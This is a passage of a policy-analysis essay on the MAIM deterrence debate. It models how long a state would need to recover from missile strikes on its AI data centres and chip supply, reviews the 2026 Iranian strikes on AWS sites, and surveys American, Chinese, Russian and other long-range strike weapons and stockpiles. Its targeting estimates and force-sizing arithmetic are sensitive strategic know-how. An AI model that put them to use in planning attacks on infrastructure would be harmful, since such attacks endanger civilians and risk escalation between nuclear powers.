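Some of the RAND critics have turned this criticism into proposals. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep pace in AI and, above all, make its AI sector harder to destroy by dispersing, hiding, hardening and duplicating its parts. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also want to deter conflict over AI by making the AI sector more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

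Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would keep AI projects open to one. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a hidden and heavily fortified race would produce panic and uncontrolled escalation. Both sides can claim some support from the Cold War, since nuclear stability required weapons that could survive an attack and cities that could not. Whether a data centre is more like a weapon or a city depends on whether it is about to produce a decisive weapon or is merely valuable.

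A leading state might also try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that wants to avert a preventive war by signaling that it would not use a decisive advantage to override its rival's sovereignty. Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a country once it was strong enough to ignore outside pressure. But without some reassurance, a state that protected its AI projects would leave its rival just as frightened and with fewer ways to act.

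### How China might take the threat

Most accounts of official Chinese thinking in this debate come from Western analysts. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as building the most capable model. Delaney adds that a larger number of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

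*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, predicts that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly were imminent. Xi might act if he saw a monopoly coming, but he may not see one now. Until he does, China has little reason to threaten American data centres. Beijing would find it hard to comply with an American threat against Chinese data centres, because it would not think it was doing what the threat prohibited. The threat would look like one against Chinese industry in general, and Hu Xijin's call to treat a strike as a declaration of war suggests how some Chinese commentators would react.

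Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes nuclear strategy scholars who study how missile defences and cyber capabilities affect the nuclear balance. Since they already count those as nuclear questions, they would probably count missile strikes on Chinese infrastructure as one too.

### Where the two sides part

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that the race is dangerous and that rivals will see each other's progress badly. The real disagreements are narrower:

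1. How quickly would AI that improves itself turn a small lead into a decisive one? Future AI progress may provide evidence on this before any government has to act.

2. How much would a state keep if it gave up the riskiest projects? The answer depends on how much of its AI industry rivals would leave alone, and on whether they stopped too.

3. Does leaving AI projects exposed reassure rivals, or tempt them to strike?

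4. Would leaders fear losing the race more than they feared the victim's retaliation? Wildeford and Delaney doubt it, and nobody can test the answer safely.

Whether the victim would know that a strike was non-nuclear matters for the fourth question, but neither side gives it much attention. When Hendrycks and Khoja, Arnold or Mazarr discuss misperception, they mean misjudging a rival's AI. Wildeford and Delaney mention misread warning signals only as a known danger of nuclear deterrence, without applying the point to a missile aimed at a data centre. Delaney later does so in an endnote, writing that China's long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles seem to give it no way to launch a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear, which might make China especially reluctant to use them.

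## Would a conventional strike disable a frontier AI effort?

A missile strike that destroys a data centre also destroys its chips and interrupts their computations, but it disables the AI effort only if the victim can't recover soon. The victim can buy more chips, take over chips that other companies were using, or find ways to do the same work with fewer. Most people arguing about MAIM have focused on whether leaders would dare to strike, and have said much less about how long the victim would need to recover.

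### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 estimates how long recovery would take. Oscar Delaney mentored the modeller, and Abecassis and Khoja commented on the work, so people on both sides of the MAIM debate read it.

The model tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of arithmetic a developer can do with the efficiency of its software. If a new training method needs half as many operations for the same result, the effective compute of every chip doubles. The modeller sets the amount of effective compute that a dangerous AI would require, using milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These milestones include superintelligence and an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. The delay is how much later the defending country reaches the target after a strike than it would have without one.

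The result depends on three inputs. The first is Romeo Dean's forecast of growth in the world's stock of AI chips. The second is a group of datasets from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, on each country's share of those chips and how it is spread over sites. Epoch has little data on China, so the modeller starts from a separate estimate that China has about 14% of the world's compute, and lowers this to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote rental. The third input is the AI Futures Project's account of software progress, in which developers with more compute find better methods faster.

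The modeller then tries attacks of increasing scope.

The smallest strikes hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply, but not both. Companies have put most of their AI chips into a few dozen very large sites, so an attacker could in principle destroy 50% to 90% of a country's compute by hitting only those sites. Losing that compute would barely delay superintelligence, because the country adds more compute each year than it did the year before.

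As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of chips would double every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it without slowing new deliveries. A year later the country has 55% of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after two years it has 78%. It is about ten months behind schedule after the first year, four months after the second and two months after the third.

Attacks on the chip supply cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Very few factories make or package the most advanced AI chips, and the modeller thinks losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years. But this works only if the attacker moves early. By the time there is clear evidence of very powerful AI, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs, so the delay from losing future ones levels off at a low value.

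An attack on both the data centres and the chip supply has about the same peak effect, but it stays useful until later. Once the defender has lost most of its existing chips, it depends more on new ones, so losing the factories hurts it even at a late stage.

In the largest scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the defender's compute and then 90% of whatever the defender adds each month. This is far more effective. In the doubling example, the defender would have a tenth of its planned chips, and its hardware would be about 3.3 years behind schedule, for as long as the attacks continued. But a state that has to bomb its rival every month is fighting a war, and proponents of MAIM present strikes as a way to avoid war.

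In all these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The modeller's rule of thumb is that strikes in general cause a delay of one to five years. Even the shorter delays require several dozen successful attacks on a nuclear power's territory and on its chip suppliers, and an attack of that size is harder to present as a limited action than a single missile.

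### How far to trust the model

The most important assumption is that the defender keeps building at full speed. The modeller admits that a real attack would probably frighten off private investors and insurers, and that the delays hold only if the government is prepared to pay whatever it takes to keep to the original schedule. In the doubling example, if deliveries of new chips fell by half after the strike, the country would be about 16 months behind schedule two years later, rather than four.

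It is uncertain whether a government would make up the difference, but a strike would make it more likely. A leadership that has just been bombed because its AI was about to become decisive has learned how much its rival values that AI. The United States and China could both afford to take over building data centres if they judged national survival to be at stake. The full-speed defender is therefore a reasonable assumption for a state determined to finish, which is the kind MAIM most needs to deter, but a poor one for a state that was racing half-heartedly.

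A second assumption favours the attacker. The modeller chooses the share of compute destroyed, so the model estimates the delay if an attacker destroys 90% of a country's chips, but not the chance that it could. Missiles that miss or that the defender shoots down would shorten the delay.

The model is also limited to chips and the factories that make them. A large attack would kill skilled people, disrupt electricity supplies and probably push the country into a wider conflict that competed for money and attention, all of which would lengthen the delay. The software forecast includes an intelligence recursion. Someone who doubts that one will happen should expect a longer delay, but would also see less reason to strike.

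### Making up lost chips with better software

A missile cannot destroy what researchers already know about training models efficiently, and they keep learning more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then used the fitted line

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. This gave k = 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

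A strike that destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips would cut its compute tenfold. If software gains make training six times more efficient each year, they would offset that loss in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years. So even without buying more chips, the country could, after about 15 months, train models as capable as those it could train just before the strike.

On the same scale, a tenfold cut in training compute lowers C by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. In 2025 the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the strike would undo about eight months of progress at that pace.

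Neither figure is precise. The three LLaMA families gave efficiency gains of about 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and Ho and colleagues report a full range from 1× (no gain) to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier paper led by Ho, which found a gain of 3× a year between 2012 and 2023, and argues that the rate from 2023 to 2025 was between 16× and 60×.

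That last estimate measures how much cheaper it becomes to match a level that someone has already reached. A developer rebuilding after a strike would similarly be trying to regain a level it knows is attainable. But the cheap models behind the estimate were built by an industry with all its chips working, while the developer would have lost most of its own.

Losing compute also slows software progress, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips. The table shows how long software progress alone would take to make up for a tenfold loss of compute, first at the normal pace of research and then at half that pace.

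| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the estimate | Normal research speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier paper, cited by MIRI | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, low end | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, high end | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Nobody knows how far research would slow. Half speed is a guess, and the true speed could be lower after a tenfold loss of compute. The table also leaves out new chips, which would shorten all these times. Still, most entries fall between one and three years, close to the LessWrong results, although the two calculations share little beyond the idea of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post on a different subject, gives a similar rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth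 one to two years.

These rates may already be out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted a line to the logarithm of these figures and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. More compute can lower perplexity just as better methods can, so the acceleration can't be converted directly into a new efficiency rate. If better methods account for even part of it, a developer would recover from a strike sooner than the sixfold estimate implies.

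### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

A month after OpenAI's release, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high.

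An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the past few years, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. American companies own many times that number, so a strike that destroyed 90% of US compute would leave more than enough for such a run.

Replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong user pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, not all, so the strongest may have needed more than this figure. The last training run is also only the end of a long process. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers use so much of it to find out what to train.

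The case that a strike would work is getting stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Human researchers who survive an attack can keep thinking without a data centre, but AI researchers need chips to run. The nearer a country comes to an intelligence recursion, the more a strike on its data centres would also disable its researchers, and the less plausible the "normal speed" column becomes. Anthropic's disclosure therefore makes a strike look less effective against today's projects, but the growing share of research done by AI would make it more effective against the projects that rivals would most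 want to stop.

The disclosure also makes it harder to choose what to attack. backslashN worries that agreements which rely on watching the largest computing clusters will fail if smaller ones are enough to build dangerous models. An attacker would have the same problem, because a list of the largest sites would no longer cover all the sites that mattered.

### Pooling the chips that survive

Many companies own a country's compute, and they use much of it for work unrelated to building better AI. The quickest way to recover from a strike is therefore to take chips from everyone else and give them to the leading project. In the LessWrong model, the government gives one developer 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and the developer uses all of it for research. This nearly offsets the modelled damage from attacking both data centres and chip supply.

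Suppose the leading developer holds a quarter of the country's compute and uses 37% of that to serve customers, where 37% is the modeller's starting figure. That leaves it with about 16% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's compute, evenly across all owners. If the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what remains, it has 9% of the original total, all for research. The country has lost 90% of its compute, but the project the attacker wanted to stop has lost less than half its research compute. At a sixfold efficiency gain each year, it would make up that loss in about four months.

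An attack on the chip supply alone could even speed the project up for a while. It destroys no installed chips, and if the shock leads the government to pool them, the developer's share of national compute rises from 16% to 90% in the modeller's example. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, might prompt Washington to give the top American laboratory more compute than it had before.

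Pooling the surviving chips would be harder than a simple count of them suggests. An attacker who hits the largest sites would probably destroy more of the leading developer's chips than of anyone else's. The remaining chips would be scattered and of different kinds, but a single large training run works best on chips with very fast links between them, which is one reason companies build such huge sites. Scattered chips are better suited to running many separate experiments or copies of an AI researcher. Diverting them to the frontier effort would also cut off businesses and public services that depended on AI, in a country already under attack.

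The reserve also shrinks if a government draws on it before an attack, as a state rushing to superintelligence might do by pooling its chips. If the leading project already had 90% of the national compute, losing nine-tenths of it would be a true tenfold loss, with no idle chips to fall back on. Pooling after a strike protects a country with a large commercial AI industry much better than one that has already put all its chips into a single project.

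### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The only large data centres that a state has openly attacked belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain by exploding nearby. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, an authority on data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military.

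AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut power to its equipment, and that in some places water used to fight the fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). The attack disabled two of the three "availability zones" in the Emirates, groups of data centres that AWS keeps separate so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop the others. Basic storage, database and computing services failed. Kahn (2026) writes that the outages reached banking and payments.

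AWS warned at once that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Iran hit the sites again during the war, and by the time of an uneasy truce the company expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. It was still replacing equipment and gave no completion date.

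The buildings were as fragile as Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect. The attackers used drones rather than the hypersonic missiles that dominate the MAIM debate, and the damage had not been fully repaired half a year later.

Most customers of the damaged data centers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to the September AWS statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Those who lost all their data had kept it in one place. An AI developer could easily avoid that mistake with its most valuable files. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

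But the customers could move only because the rest of Amazon's network was intact and had room for them. The attacks hit a small part of one company's computing capacity, whereas a disabling strike would aim to destroy most of a country's. An AI developer that lost its data centres in such a strike would have to compete with every other operator for chips. Justin Copie, whose company works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

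The attacks also provide some evidence about whether investors would keep building. Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and in the weeks before the September announcement it unveiled a third data-centre campus in Louisiana, costing $6 billion. Neither the war nor the loss of an entire region seems to have slowed its building. But Louisiana is far from Iran, and investors might behave very differently after an attack on Louisiana.

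### Dispersal and hardening

The Gulf attacks show that the dispersal Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller recommend is valuable, but that the sites must be far apart. Iran's strikes damaged several of the separate zones in AWS's Bahrain region, and the company acknowledged that this exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Designers plan for zones to fail separately, through accidents, but an enemy can hit several in the same week. The customers who recovered were the ones with copies in another region.

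A continental country can disperse its data centres much more widely than Bahrain can. An attacker would already have to find and destroy dozens of sites, and each new one adds to that number. Dispersal slows the connections between chips and requires more power lines, staff and security. These drawbacks may be serious for the final training run of a very large model, but they should matter less for research carried out by thousands of AI systems working mostly in parallel, which is the kind of work rivals fear most.

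Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates began to consider underground data centres after the attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that hardening a data centre by building it underground would add four to eight years to a two-year project.

Combined with the LessWrong results, that estimate suggests a further conclusion, that a state that cares mainly about speed would do better to build above ground, keep copies of its weights and code elsewhere, and accept the risk of a strike. Burying the project would certainly delay it by those years, while a strike would delay it by perhaps one to three, and only if it came and succeeded. The threat of a strike would then not slow the state as proponents expect, because they expect the delay to come from the effort of hiding underground. The state might still bury a small reserve of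 chips as insurance.

### What a few years are worth

The RAND objection to MAIM was that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives up or is attacked. If an attack only delays the programme, the objection becomes stronger. Let d be the share of the prize that the racing state still expects to collect after a successful strike. The earlier formula, in which d was zero, then becomes

q > (V − S)/((1 − d)V + P),

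where q is the chance of a successful attack needed to make stopping the better choice, V the value of finishing, S the value of stopping and P the extra harm from being attacked. With V at 100, S at 40 and P at 50, as before, a state that expects to keep half the prize is deterred only if q exceeds 60%, up from 40%. And if there is no extra harm, so that P is zero, no strike can deter it, however certain.

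The size of d depends on how close the race is. A two-year delay means little to a state that is five years ahead, but Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart. At that distance, even a one-year delay could reverse their order, and the loser might get nothing. The best argument for the threat is that the attacker only has to delay its rival's project long enough to overtake it.

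The gap in compute makes it difficult for China to disable the American effort with a conventional strike. Astral Codex Ten puts American compute at ten times China's. If so, a strike that destroyed 90% of American compute would only reduce it to China's level, before any pooling of what survived, and American researchers would keep their knowledge. China also relies on Nvidia chips, legally imported or smuggled, so attacking the American chip supply would damage its own. An American strike that destroyed 90% of China's compute would leave it with about a hundredth of America's, but the United States has less need to strike because it already has more compute. Either attacker would gain time only if its own data centres survived retaliation.

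The attacker would also have trouble using the time well. The modeller doubts that bombing would lead to the verified stalemate that MAIM's proponents hope for, or to a useful pause for AI safety research. A government that had lost its data centres would probably move what remained into dispersed and hardened sites under military control, tell outsiders as little as possible, and prioritise the AI capabilities most useful against its attacker. If the danger was that the builders might lose control of the project, they would be rebuilding it in a greater hurry and with fewer outsiders able to check their work.

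## Which states could reach the targets, and with what?

Many armed forces could hit one data centre. To delay a large country's AI effort by a year or more, an attacker would have to get past air defences and hit several dozen data centres, and probably the chip factories too. The United States could attempt that against China with non-nuclear weapons, but doing so would start a war. China has more reason to attempt such an attack, because it is behind in the AI race, but its conventional weapons cannot yet reach most of the United States.

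### Dark Eagle and Conventional Prompt Strike

The United States never built the weapon the Pentagon wanted in 2003, which was meant to strike anywhere in the world within an hour. According to the Congressional Research Service, American planners first sought gliders that could reach deep into an adversary's territory, then put more of their effort into shorter-range ones for regional wars. The first to enter service is the Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, or Dark Eagle, which soldiers fire from a trailer. The Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) gives its reported range as 1,725 miles, about 2,800 km. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike uses the same rocket and glider but can be fired from ships and submarines. The Navy is fitting it first to its three Zumwalt-class destroyers.

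US Strategic Command, which also commands the country's nuclear forces, controls the use of Dark Eagle under the direction of the president and the secretary of defense, so a local commander could not fire one on their own authority.

Dark Eagle has a range of 1,725 miles, so the targets it could reach depend on where its launchers are. Guam, the nearest American territory, is about 1,800 miles from the Chinese mainland, so missiles fired from there would fall just short. The Army first deployed the system abroad in July 2025, to Australia, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army activates Bravo Battery for Dark Eagle Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon system*, but Australia is even farther from China. A battery in Japan or the Philippines could reach well into China's interior, but the host government would have to agree, and it would expect China to retaliate with missiles. Ships wouldn't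 need a host government's permission, but to get close enough they would have to sail within range of China's anti-ship missiles.

Where a missile is based can also alarm a country that isn't the target. In April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked for the Dark Eagle missile to use against Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Dark Eagle in the Desert* (2026) doubts the stated purpose and notes that the missile could probably hit Moscow from the Middle East.

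The request seems to have led to nothing. The Pentagon had made no decision when the Miami Herald reported it, and KRIS TV, a Texas broadcaster, reported soon afterwards that the Army had never fired the weapon in combat. On 30 November Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the programme, called the first battery "fully fielded". Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* mentions no combat use since the KRIS TV report. Dark Eagle has taken part in exercises, most recently in the Pacific in June 2026 (Rickert 2026, *Dark Eagle at Valiant Shield 26*).

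A rival can therefore judge the threat only by the missile's flight tests. The first two, in October 2021 and June 2022, failed, and the Pentagon called off two more in 2023 after pre-flight checks. Three tests since June 2024 have succeeded, one of them over more than 2,000 miles of the Pacific. The Pentagon's testing office said in March 2026 that it would not have enough data to judge the missile's effectiveness in combat until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026).

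The larger problem is the small number of missiles. A battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles. The Army plans to field two more batteries by the 2028 fiscal year (DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*), which would give it up to 24 missiles ready to fire. For 2027 it has requested $446.6 million for development and $301.8 million for procurement. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that a similar missile would cost $41 million if the Army bought 300, and Army officials have since said that the first eight would cost more than that each. Even at $41 million, the entire procurement request would pay for only seven missiles.

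Congress may change these sums, but the request would only complete a small force. Twenty-four missiles might destroy a few heavily defended sites, but they could not disable an AI effort spread over dozens of sites. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, told Congress in 2025 that the Army was about to test long-range missiles costing a tenth as much. If those work, the Army could buy more missiles in the 2030s.

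### American bombers and cruise missiles

An American disabling strike would depend mainly on older weapons. Ships and submarines fire the Tomahawk cruise missile at targets up to about 1,000 miles away. Aircraft carry the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM), which is stealthy and, in its current version, flies more than 500 miles. A Tomahawk fired from offshore could reach much of eastern China but not the western provinces, where the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build data centres since 2022. A bomber would have to fly into Chinese airspace to hit data centres there.

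The United States carried out a similar strike in June 2025. Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri to Iran, bombed two nuclear sites and flew home, while a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at a third. The operation hit only three sites, and Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defences beforehand. The United States has about twenty B-2s and is building a successor, the B-21.

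The 2026 war with Iran is better evidence of what the United States can do on a large scale. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, according to *Last Rounds?*, a munitions study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They relied on long-range missiles in the first days, then switched to short-range guided bombs once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. The bombs cost less than $100,000 each, while a JASSM, a long-range missile with the same 1,000-pound payload, costs $2.6 million.

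That switch would be very hard to repeat over China, whose air defences are far stronger. Aircraft with short-range bombs have to fly over enemy territory, so the United States would first need to win control of the air by attacking radars, airfields and missile batteries across the country. Any Chinese government would see this as much more than a limited attack on computers.

The alternative is to fire everything from outside the defences. Suppose the target list has fifty sites and the attacker, expecting to lose many missiles on the way, launches twenty at each. That comes to 1,000 missiles, about as many Tomahawks as the United States fired at Iran. It owns enough, but only those already loaded on nearby ships and submarines could be fired at short notice. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61, a guided-missile submarine carries up to 154, and ships have to return to port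 to reload. CSIS thinks the 1,000 Tomahawks fired at Iran may have been nearly all that were available in the region. Gathering as many in the western Pacific would take weeks, and China would see it happening.

### What the war with Iran used up

According to CSIS estimates in Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026), the United States had at least 3,100 Tomahawks and about 4,400 JASSMs before the war. It used more than 1,000 Tomahawks and 1,100 JASSMs, which leaves roughly 2,100 and 3,300.

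JASSM stocks should recover within a year, because the Air Force has been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade. Tomahawk stocks will take much longer. The Navy asked for 785 in its 2027 budget, but CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that the first of these will arrive in March 2030 and that the stock will return to its pre-war level late that year. Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) gives a later CSIS estimate of late 2030 to early 2031.

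By November CSIS was warning that a shortage of long-range missiles might force American units to use weapons with ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*). Almost none of China's interior lies within 300 miles of anywhere American forces could safely fire from. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan to restock after using $24 billion of major munitions in seven weeks (John, 2026, *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*). The stocks may fall again, because President Trump was considering whether to resume the Iran war (Park, 2026, *Munition Inventories*).

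The shortage probably wouldn't prevent a first strike on Chinese AI, but it would matter in the following weeks, when China might respond by attacking American bases or Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) judged in August that the depleted arsenal could no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. An American president who fired a thousand more missiles at data centres would enter that war with even fewer. If the decisive period of the AI race comes before 2031, the American threat will be weakest around the time it is needed.

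CSIS notes that American forces have shown great skill in recent operations, whereas China has no recent combat experience and did badly in its last war, against Vietnam in 1979. That difference may help to deter China until the stocks recover. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the Chinese military is ready for battle.

### China and the width of the Pacific

China has thousands of missiles, nearly all for use in its own region. The DF-17, which carries a glider, has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km, enough to reach Taiwan and much of Japan. The DF-26 has a range of about 4,000 km, enough to reach Guam, and can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. China built up these forces while the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which lapsed in 2019, barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According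 to the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* (2026), the Precision Strike Missile was the first American missile used in combat that the treaty would have banned.

China's DF-27 missile is the exception to the regional pattern. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military gives it a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km and lists it as able to attack both ships and land targets (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). At the upper end of that range, it can reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the mainland United States. In *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, Erickson calls China the first country to field a conventional intercontinental ballistic missile. China has thus come closer than the United States to the weapon that American planners described in 2003. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University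 predicted that missiles for "rapid global precision attacks" would become important to major powers.

Delaney's doubts about a recognisably non-nuclear Chinese strike rested on older missiles. The DF-27 gives China a conventional option, though American sensors could not confirm that the warhead was conventional. Even so, three things limit what China could do with it:

1. Most of the United States is too far away. From north-eastern China, 8,000 km reaches the Pacific coast and part of the north-west, but not the centre, the south or the east.

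2. The Pentagon's public figures do not show how many DF-27s China has, and it would want many of them for attacking American ships in a war over Taiwan.

3. A conventional warhead has to land very close to the building it is meant to destroy, whereas a nuclear one can miss by hundreds of metres. Hitting a building from 8,000 km away is difficult, and China has never done it in combat.

China has no good substitute. Its H-6 bombers are not stealthy and descend from a 1950s Soviet design. Two of them flew near Alaska alongside Russian bombers in July 2024, but Alaska is far from most American data centres. Submarines with cruise missiles would have to cross the Pacific undetected by the US Navy. The United States has bases in Japan and South Korea, access to others in the Philippines, and tankers and aircraft carriers to extend its reach. China has no comparable bases in the Americas.

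American air defences contribute little to the asymmetry in reach. The United States has only a few dozen interceptors able to stop intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon is still developing its Golden Dome system. The Pentagon says that China's build-up has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). If China built several hundred DF-27s and extended their range, the asymmetry would shrink quickly.

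For now, China probably finds it easier to learn what American laboratories are doing, but it can reach few of their data centres. The United States can reach more of China's data centres but would know less about which ones mattered. The MAIM proposal assumes mutual vulnerability, which may exist for lower-level attacks such as hacking, but only the United States has much ability to threaten physical strikes.

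China could far more easily attack Taiwan's chip factories, which are within range of nearly all its missiles. But that would start the war over Taiwan that both governments have spent decades preparing for, and AI would be only one of many things at stake.

### Russia

Russia has no AI developer near the frontier and few advanced chips. It therefore can't hope to win the race, and it would lose little if an enemy bombed its data centres in return, so an American threat against Russian AI wouldn't deter it. Russia is also the country that Hendrycks and Khoja thought might be driven to outright war.

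Russia is better able than China to reach the United States with conventional weapons. Its bombers can fly over the Arctic and release Kh-101 cruise missiles, which travel well over 2,000 km, and its newest submarines can fire Kalibr cruise missiles from the Atlantic or the Pacific. Russian factories have made enough missiles to sustain years of attacks on Ukraine, sometimes with dozens of cruise missiles in a night. But the war uses up most of the missiles, and Ukraine destroyed several of the bombers in June 2025. Russia's intermediate-range Oreshnik missile, which it has fired at Ukraine, can reach targets across Europe from Russian territory but not the American interior.

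Most of these weapons have nuclear versions. The Kh-101's is the Kh-102, and the Kalibr, the Oreshnik and the air-launched Kinzhal can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

Ukraine's defence against Russia's Kinzhal missile suggests that a state could protect at least a few data centres from hypersonic missiles, though Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that nobody can. Russia has fired the Kinzhal at Ukraine nearly 100 times, and American Patriot interceptors have stopped most of the Russian hypersonic missiles, according to KRIS TV. That record may not carry over to true gliders like Dark Eagle, because the Kinzhal is closer to a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. A Patriot battery also protects only a small area, so defending dozens of data centres would take a great many interceptors, which are scarce. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*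 estimates that the war with Iran used about half of the American stock of Patriots.

### Britain, France, India, Israel and Iran

Britain and France could each hit a distant site or two. British submarines carry Tomahawks, French ships and submarines carry a cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 km, and both air forces have the shorter-range Storm Shadow. Their only intercontinental weapons are nuclear. Their conventional missiles can reach parts of Russia, but Russia has no frontier AI effort to disable, and neither country could reach China's without American help.

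India's rival is China. India's BrahMos cruise missile has a range of several hundred kilometres, enough to reach Tibet and the border regions. The Indian ballistic missiles that can reach all of China are meant to carry nuclear warheads, so Beijing would have good reason to assume that an incoming one was nuclear.

Israel has demonstrated more ability to strike at long range than any of these three. Its aircraft flew about 1,000 miles to attack Iran in June 2025 and again, alongside the Americans, in 2026, and they struck far more than a few dozen targets. They had American support, and Iran's air defences collapsed early. The only developers building frontier AI within Israel's range are foreign companies in the Gulf states, with which Israel is not at war.

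Iran cannot reach the American mainland because its longest-range missiles fly only about 2,000 km. It also has no nuclear weapons. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that, after the American campaign, Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones that could threaten the region (Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles*).

### When the data centres stand abroad

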